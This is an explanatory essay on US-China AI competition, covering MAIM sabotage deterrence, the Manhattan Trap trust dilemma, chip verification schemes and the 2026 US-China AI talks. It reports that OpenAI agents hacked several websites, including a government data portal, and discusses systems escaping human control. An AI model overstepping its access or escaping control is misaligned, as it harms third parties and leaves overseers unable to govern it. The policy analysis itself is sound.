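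Mutual vulnerability also helped the superpowers cooperate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes an argument that they agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each could destroy the other. In 1946 the Soviet Union had rejected an American plan for international control because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. China might see a proposal to freeze AI development at its present level the same way.

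### Visibility and the speed of change

AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile silos, which satellites can photograph. Rendall and colleagues point out that tests of AI are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could each conclude from the same evidence that they would win a war. One of them might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems.

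Large data centres are visible, but a photograph doesn't show what the chips inside are doing. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip that could prove how the chip had been used. Two blocs that distrusted each other could each supply their own processor, and the chip would lock if the processors gave different outputs.

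Inspectors would also test a random sample of new chips. If they tested one chip in a thousand, and the test never missed a compromised one, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips but only a 1 per cent chance of catching a batch of ten. Sampling would therefore make it hard to build a large secret project but do little to prevent theft, since a thief may need only one compromised chip to extract a model.

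The balance of power in AI could also change faster than governments can respond. Waltz expected a superpower that fell behind to catch up by spending more at home, which takes years. If AI systems took over most AI research, a lead of a few months could become much larger before the next annual budget. The declining power in Copeland's theory would then have very little time to decide whether to gamble.

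### Allies and companies

The United States depends on Taiwan for nearly all its leading AI chips, whereas the superpowers Waltz described could withstand the loss of an ally. China claims Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

Governments also have less control over AI than they had over missiles. Private companies build the leading models and don't always control what they do. OpenAI's agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar break-in was not a deliberate attack. A government can order its own forces to be careful, but it may learn of a company's accident only after its rival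 does.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI creates a new mutual vulnerability that could keep both sides cautious. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state would not try to dominate the world through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

This deterrent requires several steps to work:

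1. Governments believe that a rival's superintelligence project threatens their survival. Hendrycks and colleagues think it would do so whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it.
2. Their spies discover what the project is doing while there is still time to stop it.
3. They have the means to disable it. They might begin by secretly corrupting training data or model weights, then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally use missiles.
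4. The rival cannot protect the project.
5. The rival understands all this, and also trusts that ordinary AI services will be left alone.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the fourth step in the most detail. A data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in, and an enemy could attack during construction.

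Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest ways to keep the standoff from turning into a wider war. Governments could make clear which acts would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They could also allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was obeying the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to be temporary, and hope the threat of sabotage will persuade governments to accept inspections and then develop AI more safely.

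The deterrent works only if all five steps hold. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, all five would hold only about 33 per cent of the time.

### Whether the threat would work

Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to respond to a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, whereas a state sabotaging a rival's AI project would have to act before the danger was certain. Suppose a government needs four months to confirm what a rival's project is doing and two more to prepare an attack. If the project needs a year to reach a decisive advantage, the government has six months to spare. But if faster AI research cuts that year to five months, the attack comes too late.

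It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Companies train general-purpose models to sell, and the same models could help design weapons or build their successors. A company might use a data centre to write software for banks today and to train a dangerous system next month. If governments set the threshold too low, they would have to attack ordinary businesses, but if they set it too high, they might act too late.

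Sabotage may also fail, or only cause a delay. In 2025 David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, set out changes that MAIM would need before it met the conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued the same year that mutual sabotage probably won't work. Secrecy is one difficulty, because it makes sabotage safer for the attacker but weakens it as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong on their own, which helps to hide an attack. But a developer that blames a software bug will start again.

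The threat of an open attack may not be credible between nuclear powers. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a rival's apparently harmless activity. Some historical evidence supports their view. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not attack, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with until 1964. Their example of successful sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium enrichment equipment in Iran, which was not a nuclear power.

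However, the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that would influence such a decision. The newsletter Import AI reports that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AI will be extremely powerful.

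This creates a problem for MAIM, which works only if leaders take superintelligence seriously, because otherwise they have little reason to sabotage anything. Taking it seriously makes their threats credible, but it also makes a real attack more likely.

Some critics would rather reduce the dangers than threaten to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to survive the arrival of AGI, whatever course it takes, and to develop defences against AI-enabled weapons. Such preparations are useful even if nobody can tell how far a rival has got, but they offer little protection if a system escapes human control.

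### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence defeats itself. They begin with two assumptions that advocates of a race need. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments are rational, understand this, and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should not want to race, though they don't claim that either is true.

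If both assumptions hold, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. Better security could stop Chinese spies from stealing the research and ending the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack. China might not understand what is at stake, but then the United States has no rival to race. The United States might keep the project secret, but that would be very difficult at the necessary scale. Or China might expect to win the race, but only if it is very close, which would leave no time for extra safety work.

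A project that survived this stage could still lose control of its system. A system able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped. It would also have to improve extremely fast to outpace all its rivals, leaving little time to develop ways to control it. Even a country that kept control might lose its democracy, because the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

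Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each would prefer to hold back if the other did, and would race only if it expected the other to race. The payoffs below follow their explanation, with the American payoff first. Their table, read in the usual order, contradicts their explanation by giving the payoff of 2 to the side that holds back.

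| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| The United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the chance that China holds back. The United States should also hold back if 10p is greater than 2p + (1 − p), which is true when p is above 11 per cent. Inspections could therefore give each side enough confidence even if they were far from perfect.

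But this result depends on how much a country would gain by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 rather than 2, p would have to be above 50 per cent. If it were worth more than 10, the United States would race whatever China did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. An official who thinks that China won't attack and that the system will be easy to control may well choose a number that high.

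Katzke and Futerman's argument is hardest to defend in the case of subnuclear dominance. A country might race for much better drones and cyberweapons, while its rival, still protected by nuclear weapons, might not think the threat serious enough to justify an attack. The race would then be attractive and much less likely to cause a war.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. It would need the largest data centres, and no economy would yet depend on it. But the companies closest to building such a system also sell AI to millions of customers. Inspectors would have to examine companies, and sometimes buildings, that do both kinds of work, without exposing their commercial or military secrets.

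### Three risks of a race

Rendall and colleagues also oppose a race, but they rely less on the assumption that the winner would dominate the world. They name three risks: being overtaken, war, and loss of control.

The United States could be overtaken, because a race has at most one winner and an American effort might provoke China into trying harder. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is already racing to superintelligence. They also note that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd for a country in an all-out race. They argue that much of the talk about a race comes from American technology companies that would benefit from one.

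The evidence about China is reassuring but incomplete, because a government with a secret project would also avoid talking about it in public. If China were racing, American restraint could increase the risk that China overtakes the United States. The large American lead in compute makes this less worrying, since it gives the United States some time to respond.

War could start because a country fears a shift in power, or because AI leaves leaders less time to think. Rendall and colleagues worry that a weaker nuclear power might let a machine decide when to launch its missiles. The Soviet Union partly automated this decision with its "dead hand" system, which was designed to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders.

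The risk of losing control of AI has no Cold War precedent. A race would leave less time for safety research and make it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work together. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a 10 per cent or higher chance of disaster rather than fall behind. By comparison, they report that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million on the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

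Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead and then use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this would work only if China didn't attack first and American leaders chose to use the lead that way. They doubt the Trump administration would.

Instead, they want governments to share safety research, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But AI safety research may be harder to share. Hatz describes research showing that countries need more trust to exchange complex safety technology, because their experts have to work closely together and may reveal secrets. A method for controlling a model could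 also help a rival build a better one.

### A third AI power

A third country could affect this standoff without having a leading AI developer. Hendrycks and colleagues say a state can expect sabotage if any rival considers its project too dangerous. Russia, for example, has far less compute than the United States or China but has skilled hackers and nuclear weapons.

More potential saboteurs would make a secret bid for dominance riskier, but would also cause more false alarms. Suppose each rival has an independent 10 per cent chance per year of mistaking an ordinary project for a dangerous one and attacking it. The chance of at least one mistaken attack per year is 10 per cent with one rival and 19 per cent with two. The victim would also find it harder to identify the attacker. If Russia secretly damaged an American data centre, the United States might blame China.

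A third power that could build superintelligence would also make restraint harder. In the trust dilemma above, the United States needed only an 11 per cent chance that China would hold back. If it needed the same chance that two independent and equally trustworthy rivals would both hold back, each would have to be at least 33 per cent likely to do so, or 71 per cent if the threshold were 50 per cent. An agreement between the United States and China alone would also give the third country time to catch up.

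A third power could also complicate inspections. Aarne and Petrie think a system in which each bloc supplies its own processor would work best with only two blocs. Other countries could rely on the same chips as long as they trusted the two blocs not to collude. If a third power insisted on its own processor, the system would cost more and engineers would have another component to check.

### The US-China dialogue

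The two governments have begun to discuss some of these dangers. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while the Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference matters little, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

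An incident channel could help most when a company loses control of its agents. If Chinese officials found an American AI system in their power grid, they could ask Washington about it before deciding how to respond. But by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two governments would also have to decide whether a stolen model counts as an incident. The channel would help less with secret sabotage, because the government responsible would have a strong reason to lie.

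Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes a Chinese state news agency's report that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control.

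The promise addresses the fear that machines might start a war, but it would be hard to verify, because even an officer who approves an AI system's recommendation in five seconds is technically involved in the decision. The promise also doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI. At the same gathering, Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

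The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told reporters before the summit that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He thought Trump was willing to talk partly because Trump believed the United States was ahead. If Chan is right, the talks could become harder to sustain as China catches up.

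Competition over chips has intensified. Three days before the leaders met, the United States announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rules require licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempt companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures. Such controls may help the United States keep its lead, but they give China more reason to fear falling permanently behind.
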